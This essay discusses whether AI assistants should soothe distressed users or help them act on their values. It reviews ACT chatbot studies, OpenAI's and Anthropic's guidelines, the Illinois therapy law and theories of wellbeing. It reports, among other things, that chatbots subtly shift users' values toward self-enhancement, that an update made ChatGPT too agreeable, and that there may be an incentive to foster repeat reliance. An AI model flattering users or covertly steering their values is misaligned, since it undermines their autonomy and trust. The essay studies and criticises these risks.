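*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about AI systems and the institutions around them. It criticises the common practice of inferring what people want from their choices. A ranking of options doesn't include the reasons behind it, so someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Preference models share this limitation.

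The second way is to write values down in ordinary language. An instruction to "be helpful" does not determine what an assistant should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A plain-text record of what a user cares about can also mix her values with slogans and with suggestions she merely went along with.

Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which ones a person should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. One restriction is that a value must be part of what the person considers living well, not just a means to something else, so "acquiring wealth" doesn't count. Another is that a new value should improve on an old one, for example by including something the old one left out.

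In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant that he is interested in healthy living. A system that treated this as a target to optimise might try to improve his blood tests or lengthen his life. An assistant with a thick model would ask what he values about being healthy, and might learn that he wants vitality and joy in physical activity. A diet that improved his blood tests but left him too tired to play football would then be a poor plan.

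They also describe a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed for finding such values. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, including how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a fixed answer, such as telling her not to do it because the Bible forbids it. When asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice, they mentioned chances for her to consult trusted mentors and to connect the decision with her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own value did not win.

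This suggests that people can get beyond their first answers, and that many of them accept the method. But the participants were deciding how ChatGPT should treat someone else, and this work has not shown that an assistant can help users live by their own values. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Training a small model to deliver ACT

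An assistant that represents values accurately could still be bad at talking about them. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) tested whether training could teach ACT to Llama-3.2-3b-Instruct, a small, openly available language model. A larger model, Mistral-Large, wrote both sides of 100 therapy transcripts, and another model checked them. Tahir scored the transcripts and kept the best 50, which contained 1,250 exchanges.

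Tahir used them to train the model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the therapist's replies. Odds ratio policy optimisation (ORPO) used pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each method, one version wrote out its reasoning before replying and another did not. Tahir also tested the original model both ways, making six versions in all.

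Each version then held 150 sessions of 25 turns with patients simulated by GPT-5 mini from the same 150 profiles. A copy of Mistral-Large that Tahir had fine-tuned on human ratings scored the sessions for consistency with ACT and for empathy.

| Version | ACT fidelity, without → with written reasoning | Empathy, without → with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 → 26.9 | 5.45 → 5.29 |
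| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 → 24.8 | 4.72 → 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.5 → 29.6 | 5.76 → 5.68 |

ORPO raised ACT fidelity by about half a standard deviation over the original model with written reasoning, whereas imitation lowered it. Tahir attributes this to ACT depending more on how a therapist responds than on what she says, so that a model imitating a few transcripts learns the phrases but not the manner. When both models wrote out their reasoning, the ORPO version scored higher than the original with only 60% of the simulated patients.

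These scores are limited evidence because the simulated patients had no lives outside the conversation in which to act on their values. The fidelity scale measures only whether the therapist's replies follow ACT, and a single session cannot show whether a patient would come back or improve. The judge was also a version of the model that wrote the training transcripts, and may have favoured its own style. But if that bias fully explained the scores, the versions that imitated those transcripts most directly should have scored well, and they scored worst.

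Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, took emotionally intense moments from recordings of real ACT sessions and had GPT-5.2, working inside an ACT-based system, write a reply to the client. Eleven raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, compared these replies with what the therapists had said, without knowing which was which. The raters gave the model's replies an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the therapists' 3.52. They judged 90% of the model's replies consistent with ACT, compared with 38% of the therapists'.

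That does not make GPT-5.2 the better therapist. Its replies averaged 84 words across all the moments Kamber and colleagues selected, while the therapists' averaged 30. A brief remark that works between two people who know each other can seem inadequate in writing. No client received the model's replies. Current models can evidently write in the style of ACT, but neither study tested whether that helps anyone do what matters to them.

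### When people cannot say what they value

Many people could not answer "What kind of sister do you want to be?" even when calm, let alone while feeling sick with dread. Some would offer a platitude, or whatever they thought a good person would say. ACT itself treats a lack of chosen values as a common problem, so an assistant that begins by asking about values seems to ask for something many users lack.

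A defender can answer that people rarely have a finished list of values to report. Hayes and colleagues prefer the term "constructing" values to "clarifying" them, because they doubt that people have fully formed values to discover. They describe a client who sees no connection between a fulfilling career and being a good parent until she considers what she would like to model for her children. An assistant can likewise start with something concrete, such as asking the woman why this wedding upsets her when other people's do not, or when she last behaved towards her brother in a way she was glad of afterwards.

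Software can also guess at people's values from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a chatbot chatted casually with people, and a language model inferred their values from the transcripts. For example, it might link complaints about taxes and hard work to security and control over resources. The researchers left the model's mistakes in place so that participants could see and criticise them. Users of an assistant would need the same chance, because someone who complains about taxes may just be frustrated with a form that day.

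Some people will still have no answer. The assistant can help them avoid doing anything irreversible, such as sending the flu text tonight, and otherwise comfort them. In those conversations, the aim of helping people act on their values adds little guidance to the aim of easing their distress.

### Harmful values and values shaped by oppression

Some people have clear values that are harmful. A man may want his family to fear him, or a woman with anorexia may value the discipline with which she starves herself. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) can handle some of these cases by its own criteria. If the woman restricts her food to escape anxiety, an ACT therapist would call that avoidance, however much she admires self-control.

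But these tests concern how a person holds a value, not what the value is, so the man who sincerely wants his family to fear him could pass them. Hayes and colleagues describe valuing as a choice people make in the presence of reasons but not because of them, so a therapist has little basis for arguing against a value. Edelman and colleagues leave more room for argument, because they think reflection can improve a value. The man might come to see that he wanted respect and that fear was a poor substitute. But he might not, so the values aim needs a separate rule that an assistant will not help anyone harm others, whatever they value. Most people would accept such a rule, but it means the developer must make some moral judgements that do not come from the user.

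Values shaped by oppression are a harder case, because they often harm the person who holds them. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have come to want only what their circumstances allow. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care, obedience and standing up for themselves. The woman may say that a good sister keeps the peace because she grew up in a house where only the daughters apologised. If the assistant helps her act on that value, it helps her submit again, even though she may feel she has been true to herself.

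ACT therapists listen for phrases such as "I should" and "a good person would", which can indicate that someone is obeying a rule instead of choosing. Listening for these phrases will miss a person who has adapted so thoroughly that she sincerely feels the choice is hers. A value's origin doesn't show whether she chose it freely either. Hayes and colleagues accept that freely chosen values can come from society, and the belief that daughters should not have to apologise also has social origins. An outsider who dismisses her wish for peace as a product of her upbringing is also overruling her.

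An assistant can at least ask whether she would expect the same of her brother, or want it for a daughter of her own, and mention options she has not considered. If she still wants to keep the peace, the aim of helping her act on her values gives the assistant no good reason to stop her. Aiming to reduce her distress instead would not solve the problem, because someone who has adapted to a bad situation may report very little distress.

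### Whether asking about values plants them

An assistant that tries to discover someone's values may end up supplying them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that models can shift people's priorities without mentioning values. They asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and forbade them to promote values or recommend a decision.

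After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much descriptions of people resembled them. Those who had talked with a model shifted towards personal interests, relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who had only read the summary, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift came mainly from a rise in self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power, while concern for others changed little. All three models moved people in a similar direction. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far they moved, so avoiding assistants that seem pushy may not protect users.

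By the next dilemma, which participants considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking time may explain some of the effect. People may also be harder to sway about their own families than about strangers. Still, a brief shift could matter to the woman, because if she writes to her brother before it fades, the consequences will last longer than the shift itself.

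The models in this experiment were not trying to draw out values, which partly answers the objection to helping people act on them. Any assistant that helps someone think through a decision has to choose which considerations to raise, and that choice influences the person whether or not the assistant mentions values. Asking about values openly may be safer, because the user can at least see what the assistant is doing and object.

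The risk is probably greatest for people who are unsure what they value. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences, and that making a choice changes later preferences most when the earlier ones were weak or uncertain. If an assistant suggests "loyalty" to someone who is struggling for a word, they may well accept it gratefully. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system can then treat its own suggestion as proof of what the user values. If the assistant stores "values loyalty" in its memory, it may base its advice to that user on this for months.

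The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, treat helping a user articulate values she already held as harmless. This is sensible but hard to apply if Hayes and colleagues are right that people partly construct their values as they talk, because there may be no earlier values to compare with the ones she states. Developers can reduce the risk that the assistant supplies the value by having it ask open questions before suggesting any wording, record whether it or the user first named the value, and check on another day whether she still agrees. These steps would not prove that a value is hers, and Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

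### Crisis and the risk of lecturing

Someone who is thinking of killing himself tonight needs safety before any discussion of his values. When the safety monitor in Kamber and colleagues' ACT-based system detects suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the system ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case. A general assistant usually has no clinician to turn to, and cutting off a frightened person may also do harm, so the assistant might do better to keep talking while it helps him reach someone.

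People who favor helping users act on their values can accept this, since relief can restore the ability to act. But they then concede that reducing distress should come first in some of the highest-stakes conversations.

A milder version of the problem arises when someone wants comfort and gets what sounds like a lecture. "What kind of sister do you want to be?" can sound like a reproach, especially to someone who already thinks she has been a bad one. In Tahir's simulations, written reasoning lowered the ORPO version's ACT fidelity by about five points with patients who presented with grief. Tahir suspects that explicitly planning a reply can make it more didactic and less responsive to the patient. The comparison was small and exploratory, so this result is only suggestive. But Hayes and colleagues also find that instructions are a poor way to teach acceptance and that therapists need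 metaphors and exercises, so an assistant that only explains acceptance will probably fail to convey it.

An assistant can help someone act on their values without mentioning values. Suppose a widower writes on the anniversary of his wife's death that the house is too quiet. Hayes and colleagues say the healthy response to such a loss is to feel it fully, which can include laughing at the funny things the person did. The assistant could say it is sorry and ask what she was like. If he wants to remember her, the question helps him do that and may also comfort him.

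## The case for letting users choose, and the case for keeping assistants out of the role

A developer that chooses whether its assistant should relieve users' distress or help them act on their values makes that choice for every user. Some people think users should decide for themselves. Others think a general assistant shouldn't try to do either, and should offer a few kind words and direct people to someone who can help.

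### Letting the user set the aim

The woman with the wedding invitation is an adult, and she will live with whatever happens on Saturday. She also knows things about her brother and the funeral that an assistant can't learn from one message. If the assistant tries to help her act on her values, it may instill some of its own, and if it tries to make her feel better, it may soothe her into giving up something she cares about. If she chooses the aim, she has at least agreed to the risk.

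The assistant could ask the user, "Would you like some company tonight, or help deciding about Saturday?" She could also give it a standing instruction when she is calm, such as "If I ask for the same reassurance a third time, ask me what I'm putting off."

Taken literally, though, user choice favours the soothing reply, because she has said she wants to hear that she may stay away. An assistant that lets every request decide its aim will flatter anyone who wants flattery. The position therefore needs a limit, and the usual proposal is reflective endorsement, the approval a person would give to a feeling, choice or habit after informed thought. On this view, the assistant should serve the aim she would choose if she had slept, knew the relevant facts and had thought about what tends to happen when she cancels.

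### Wanting comfort and wanting to be someone who seeks it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the structure behind this idea in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. If she also wants her desire to quit to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

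MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Frankfurt contrast two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants to be rid of the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which desire he acts on. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's view that people exercise free will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions (their wants about which desires to act on). On this view, the unwilling addict lacks free will even when he gets the drug he craves.

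Whether an assistant should comfort a user can depend on how the user feels about wanting comfort. Suppose a nurse who has lost a patient asks an assistant for ten minutes of gentle conversation before bed. She doesn't mind wanting comfort, so the assistant should give it. Now suppose a student asks, for the ninth night in a row, whether his girlfriend is about to leave him, and he has told the assistant that he hates having to ask. He wants reassurance but doesn't want to rely on it to get through his evenings, so his own wishes give the assistant a reason to withhold it. The assistant could instead help him tolerate the doubt or plan what to say to her.

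Neither case required the developer to decide whether relief matters more than valued action. That is the main attraction of the position.

It helps much less with people who resemble the wanton, such as the many users who want comfort late at night and have never considered whether they approve of wanting it.

### Guessing at a reflection that has not happened

When a user hasn't said what she thinks of her own habit, the assistant has to guess, mostly from her behaviour. A woman who comes back every night may find the conversations useful or may be unable to stop, and the logs could look the same in both cases. The assistant might wrongly assume that she would endorse whatever she asked for, which is flattery again, or that she would want to make peace with her brother. The second mistake is harder to notice because the assistant presents its own opinion as hers.

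People's reflective views also change. Someone may be glad on Sunday that she stayed home, regret it at 50, and be glad again after another quarrel. The phrase "after informed thought" doesn't specify which of these judgements counts.

Her choice may even affect how she later judges it. If she goes and the two of them make up, she will be judging as someone who has a brother again, and will probably approve. She may approve just as sincerely of staying away if she builds a quieter life without him. Both options would then pass the test, so she couldn't use it to choose between them.

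It is also unclear why second-order desires should be decisive. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes discuss whether they are special, and consider desires implanted by a hypnotist. A more ordinary example is a student who hates needing reassurance because his father mocked him for crying. He clearly wants not to want reassurance, but that desire comes from shame, and an assistant that enforced it would be siding with his father.

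People's higher-order attitudes can conflict too. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt raises the same question about these attitudes in his later articles, and holds that having the will one wants means identifying wholeheartedly with some of them rather than others. The woman might want to be someone who doesn't run from her family, and also someone who doesn't go where people treat her with contempt. She has until Saturday to decide, and if she could identify wholeheartedly with one of these wants, she would no longer need the assistant's help.

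These problems are a good reason for an assistant not to rely on predicting what people would endorse on reflection, but a weaker reason against helping people reflect and then accepting what they decide.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI comes close to that idea in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage that warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model should consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think. It can point out that she may regret an angry email, or that a harder choice may better serve her "deeper commitments". But it should not treat its prediction of what she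 will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

For the wedding message, the assistant might point out that a false excuse is hard to take back, ask whether that matters to her, and then help with whichever message she chooses.

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new Spec, and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is close to helping users act on their values, and the user decides what matters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email is arguably an easy case too, because most people are glad the next day that they didn't send it. The case of the estranged brothers is harder because there is no such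 pattern to rely on.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explicitly define acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

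Askell and colleagues also consider users who have expressed no view of their own habits. They suggest that Claude draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally regard flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. Claude can use this to decide how to help the student who has never said that he hates asking, but its aim then comes from common opinion rather than from him.

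The constitution's statement that Anthropic wants people to leave their conversations with Claude "feeling better off" leaves room for the soothing reply. The woman might leave a good conversation feeling worse, because she has decided to go and now has to face it. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and not just their immediate interests, so they presumably want people to be better off as well as feel it. A copy of Claude that grades replies during training would need guidance on which of the two to reward.

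The companies also differ over reliance that a user is happy with. In October 2025, OpenAI defined emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. It trained ChatGPT to respond by encouraging users to contact people offline and seek professional help, and said it would expect the same of future models. A man whose friends have let him down, and who has decided after long thought that he prefers ChatGPT, could meet OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance but pass Anthropic's test. Anthropic would still want Claude to care whether he has anyone else. Which standard is better depends partly on the evidence about whether such reliance harms people.

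OpenAI gives teenagers' choices less weight than adults'. Under its principles for users under 18, models should put safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships. Few supporters of user choice would object, since their argument assumes the user is an adult.

These documents state what the companies intend and are not evidence of how their assistants behave. Anthropic warns in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Figures on behaviour come mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT on 3 October 2025 that drew on more than 170 mental health experts.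 It reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, but that percentage alone doesn't show how many remain.

### Counting return visits as success

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI told users that it does not aim to hold their attention. It said that it judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

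For most uses, counting return visits is a reasonable measure. An accountant who opens ChatGPT every morning to check formulas probably finds it useful, and counting his visits rewards OpenAI for saving him time. Emotional support is different because success often means that the person needs less of it, just as a physiotherapist would not take patients still coming every week after three years as proof of her skill.

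Suppose one assistant helps the student talk to his girlfriend, and he stops asking about her. Another spends two minutes reassuring him every night for a month. The second looks harmless when judged by time spent, since it has used only about an hour in total, but it looks like the better product when judged by how often he returns. Dropping time spent as a measure therefore doesn't remove the incentive to keep people coming back, and short, soothing replies may score well on daily returns.

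OpenAI writes in a post that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will subscribe. They often will, but people also keep paying for things they wish they used less. The company does not say in the post that it trains ChatGPT to increase return visits, and it could pay attention to return visits without optimising for them. In March 2026, OpenAI also described a commitment in the Model Spec to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But somebody has to decide which time is beneficial, and the argument is circular if the company judges that partly by whether people come back.

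By the standard of reflective endorsement, it would be better to ask users who return often whether they are glad they do. OpenAI could ask a sample of them outside the chat, some days after a conversation, and count visits for emotional support separately from visits for help with spreadsheets. In the same post, the company says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, after an update earlier in 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable. It also says that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and not give an answer.

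### Brief kindness and a referral

People who want to keep assistants out of the role would want the wedding message answered in a few lines: "I'm sorry. That sounds like a miserable way to spend the week. Is there someone who knows you both, maybe a relative, you could ring tomorrow? If the sick feeling carries on after Saturday, it would be worth talking to your doctor." The assistant would not explore the funeral, dispute her predictions or ask about her values. If she wrote again the next night, its reply would be as kind and brief as the first.

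The case for keeping assistants out of the role is that they lack the safeguards a therapist works under. A therapist owes her client a professional duty of care and can lose her licence if she neglects it. She has trained under supervision with real clients. She will also see the client again, so if her advice about the wedding was bad, she will probably find out and can help with the consequences. An assistant has no licence to lose, and although its developer may be liable for a defective product, nobody at the company is responsible for this woman in particular.

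Lack of training is the weakest of these grounds. In the study by Kamber and colleagues, raters preferred GPT-5.2's written replies to those of therapists, and developers now consult many clinicians. Lack of follow-up is more serious. If the woman goes to the wedding on the assistant's encouragement and her brother humiliates her again, she may never tell the assistant, and it will give the next person the same encouragement. Follow-up depends partly on design, though, as Kai's check-ins and clinical staff showed. The objection is therefore strongest against general assistants, which usually have no such arrangements.

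Askell and colleagues at Anthropic argue against making referral a fixed rule. They write that training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. That trait might then affect its behaviour elsewhere. They present this as their current understanding of how training generalises and offer no experiment on this rule, so the argument is only a reason for caution. Anthropic does let businesses that build on Claude tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. A bank's customer service assistant, for example, can stay out of the role entirely, and few people would want it to do otherwise.

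Referring users elsewhere can also hurt them. Someone who finally describes what is wrong and gets a helpline number in reply may conclude that it was too much for anyone to hear. The sample reply above avoids some of this by suggesting a particular kind of person to call and a time to do it. It could also help her write the first message.

### The Illinois law

Illinois has made part of this position law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*) on 1 August 2025. The act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

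Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and, under conditions, client records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Act counts "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress as therapeutic communication when it happens in a clinical or professional setting. A therapist in Chicago therefore may not have a chatbot comfort her clients between appointments, but the Act does not penalise a client who uses ChatGPT on her own.

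It is less clear whether OpenAI breaks the law when ChatGPT comforts that client. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. If this refers to a service's purpose, a general-purpose product is probably outside the definition, even when it spends an hour on someone's grief. If it refers to a service's effects, the law could apply very widely. An article from AEI, an American think tank, raises this problem for services that inadvertently improve people's mental health. The Act exempts religious counselling, self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and peer support, which only people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction can provide.

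Marketing therefore matters a great deal. Meditation guides such as Calm remain legal, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025), whereas an app called Ash is marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy" but carries a disclaimer that it is no replacement. On the narrower reading, a company could comply with the law by changing its advertising but not its chatbot's replies.

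So the law fits awkwardly with the argument behind it. It most restricts products that declare a therapeutic purpose, which are also the most likely to have clinicians involved, as Kai and Therabot did. AEI quotes one provider that has decided not to operate in Illinois. Residents who lose such a product can still discuss their troubles with a general assistant, the kind of product to which the objection about follow-up most applies. The law does protect people from mistakenly believing they are in treatment, a belief that could lead them to put off finding a therapist.

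AEI also criticises the law as economic protectionism, because the governor said it would protect the jobs of behavioural health providers as well as patients. This mixed motive is a reason to check whether the people the law keeps away from chatbots reach a professional, though it doesn't show that the restriction is bad for patients.

### People with nobody else to turn to

The main reply to the view that assistants should leave this role to professionals is that many people won't get professional help. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that even in rich countries, most people with depression do not get adequate treatment. A referral puts these people on a waiting list or sends them to a service they can't afford. The fair comparison for them is between an assistant and no help at all, and an assistant's lack of professional training is a poor reason to leave them without help.

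The argument has merit, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. An assistant still has to be better than no help at all, and nobody has yet shown that general assistants meet that standard in ordinary use.

Some people who lack a therapist still have someone else to talk to. The woman, for example, can ring her aunt. Keeping the assistant out of the role may well be better for her, because an aunt who knows both siblings can do things that no assistant can, such as sitting beside her on Saturday. The access argument is much stronger for a man who has moved to a new city after a divorce and has no one to ring, because telling him to talk to someone he trusts may only remind him that he has no such person.

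An assistant usually can't tell which of the two it is talking to until it asks. Asking takes a longer conversation than the strictest version of the keep-out position allows, though not a course of therapy. If the assistant learns that she has an aunt, it can help her write to the aunt. If it learns that he has nobody, it can keep him company tonight and help him look for a nearby bereavement or divorce group, or a clinic with a shorter waiting list.

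Over time, an always-available substitute might weaken demand for something better, as Kai may have done among its users. A health service under pressure might also treat a chatbot as a reason not to hire. Those are serious harms, but refusing to talk to the man in the new city would put the burden on him, and he has no control over how many therapists his city employs.

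## Whether painful emotions are always worth reducing

An assistant that keeps a lonely man company still has to decide whether to try to cheer him up. If his loneliness is only bad for him, he is better off with less of it. But he has lost his marriage and left his friends behind, and his sadness may be an accurate response to that. Whether he would be better off without that sadness depends partly on what makes a life go well and on whether a feeling can be correct.

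### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" in a broader sense than what the WHO-5 questionnaire measures. They mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, theories of wellbeing usually fall into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

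Hedonists think wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, for example, measured experiences by their intensity and duration. Hedonists would judge the wedding by how the woman feels over the rest of her life, so they might well object to a soothing reply that gives her one calm night and years of regret. But if she would feel equally good either way, they think she loses nothing by staying home. Hedonism is therefore the natural foundation for the distress aim, although it is compatible with different methods. People who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it, because checking whether they are enjoying a book, for example, keeps them from becoming absorbed in it. Hedonists might therefore want an assistant to help people do what matters to them, and still judge the results entirely by how those people feel.

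Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so it matters which wants count. If only present wants count, the woman should hear that she can stay away. The encyclopedia's counterexample to counting only present wants is a boy who is furious that his mother won't let him go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger.

Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime doesn't solve the problem either. Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Someone who took it would satisfy an extra desire each day without being better off, rather like the student who needs nightly reassurance about his girlfriend. Some versions of the theory therefore give priority to desires about how one's whole life goes, or to desires a person would still have if fully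 informed. These versions come close to the values aim and to reflective endorsement.

Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. If a bond with a brother is on the list, the woman may lose something by cutting him off even if she never misses him. An assistant that worked from such a list would be following neither aim, since it would treat the bond as good for her whatever she felt or valued. Critics call these theories elitist. Defenders can add autonomy to the list, or reply that a theory of what is good for people does not permit anyone to impose it. A developer could believe reconciliation would be good for her and still think an assistant should not push her towards it.

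Hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories can all count pain as bad for a person, because people want to be rid of it and any sensible list of goods would have room for pleasure and relief. Someone who thinks assistants should relieve distress therefore needs hedonism only if she also thinks that nothing besides pleasure and pain affects how well a life goes.

### The experience machine

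The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You would not know you were on it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just feel as though they have. The woman could use the machine to feel close to her brother every day while he heard nothing from her. If that would be worse for her than a real but awkward reconciliation, her wellbeing can't depend only on how she feels.

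Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) defends hedonism against Nozick's argument. Silverstein accepts that most people would refuse the machine, even if they could try it first and even if everyone they might have helped had a machine too. Their refusal shows that they care about more than how their lives feel, but it doesn't show that these other things are good for them. Silverstein thinks Nozick's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "matters", which can mean that people care about something or that it makes their lives go better.

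Silverstein argues that people can care about something that does them no good. He imagines that tobacco companies have added an addictive chemical to cigarettes, so that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake and refuses a cure, although smoking gives them no pleasure. He also draws on a psychological account in which people may come to want friendship or truth because these things have made them happy, and then go on wanting them for their own sake. A hedonist can explain the refusal to plug into the experience machine as the result of such a desire, which persists even when satisfying it would no longer make the person happier.

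*The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* argues that most people would also refuse a much happier and more productive life if they had to leave their home, family and friends forever, even though nothing in that life would be fake. So their refusal of the experience machine may have less to do with reality than Nozick thought.

The cigarette example is weaker than it looks, because smokers act on a craving, whereas people can turn down the machine calmly and after some thought. Their refusal is therefore better evidence about what is good for them. But it isn't proof, and Silverstein is right that Nozick's argument needs another premise. An assistant presents a small version of the same choice when it tells the woman that her brother surely misses her, which makes her feel better without changing anything between them.

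### When an emotion is fitting

The idea of a fitting emotion challenges the view that painful feelings are always worth reducing, other things being equal. Even someone who rejects hedonism could hold that view. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly, as a true belief does. Fear represents something as dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider is unfitting. Guilt represents one's own conduct as wrong, and grief represents a death as a loss.

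In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing an emotion's fit, meaning whether it represents its object accurately, with its other merits. In their example, a rich and generous friend will give you less if he suspects you envy him. That is a good reason not to envy him, and it may also be unkind to be pained by a friend's good fortune, but neither consideration bears on whether his possessions are enviable. In a later discussion of the paper, Yao explains that the fallacy is to infer directly from an emotion's moral merits that it represents its object accurately or inaccurately. A review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke that someone has reason to find funny and moral reason not to.

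Whether an emotion fits is therefore separate from whether it is useful or morally good to feel. "Being angry won't get you anywhere" may be sound advice, but it doesn't show that the anger is mistaken.

Some philosophers reject the comparison with true beliefs. Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, argues that people express their cares and commitments through emotions, and that which emotions are fitting depends on the person. Two sisters might then both respond fittingly to the same funeral, one with tears and the other with calm, and an assistant would have to know them well to judge. Even if fit is a kind of accuracy, an assistant usually hears only one side of a quarrel. It can tell the woman that she has good reason to be angry if her brother humiliated her in front of the mourners, but it can't tell her whether he did.

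### Grief, guilt, anger and panic

In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) writes about his mother's sudden death at 55. He grieved because she had died, not because grieving did him any good. That he would feel better if he grieved less was therefore the wrong kind of reason to grieve less, just as the comfort of a belief is the wrong kind of reason to hold it. An assistant might tell a widower that grief is wearing him out and he should try to let it go. The assistant could be right about his health, but his health is not what his grief is about, which is his wife's death.

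Cholbi (2017), in *Finding the Good in Grief*, argues that the pain of grief can be part of something valuable, not just something to put up with for a benefit. He doubts that the best grief would be painless, or that if two siblings had been equally close to their father, the one who hurt less would be better off. Both would follow if grief were like a painful injection, which people accept because it protects them from disease. He compares grief instead to the long runs he used to go on. The exhaustion hurt, and he would have avoided it in any other setting, but he found painless runs unsatisfying. He thinks grief is valuable partly because people grieve for those who helped make them who they are, and so learn about themselves.

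This is more convincing for some grief than for all grief. A runner, unlike a mourner, chooses to start and can stop when he likes. Cholbi also relies on Augustine, who wrote that after a friend's death he took delight only in tears, and a reader could reasonably conclude that Augustine needed help. Marušić's own experience is a problem for the view that bereaved people ought to go on hurting. Within a few weeks of his mother's death he could live much as he had before, although he still loved her and her death was no less of a loss. He doesn't believe he was wrong to recover, and he thinks the puzzle of how this can be so is unsolvable. An assistant doesn't need to talk the widower out of his grief, or to worry if it lifts.

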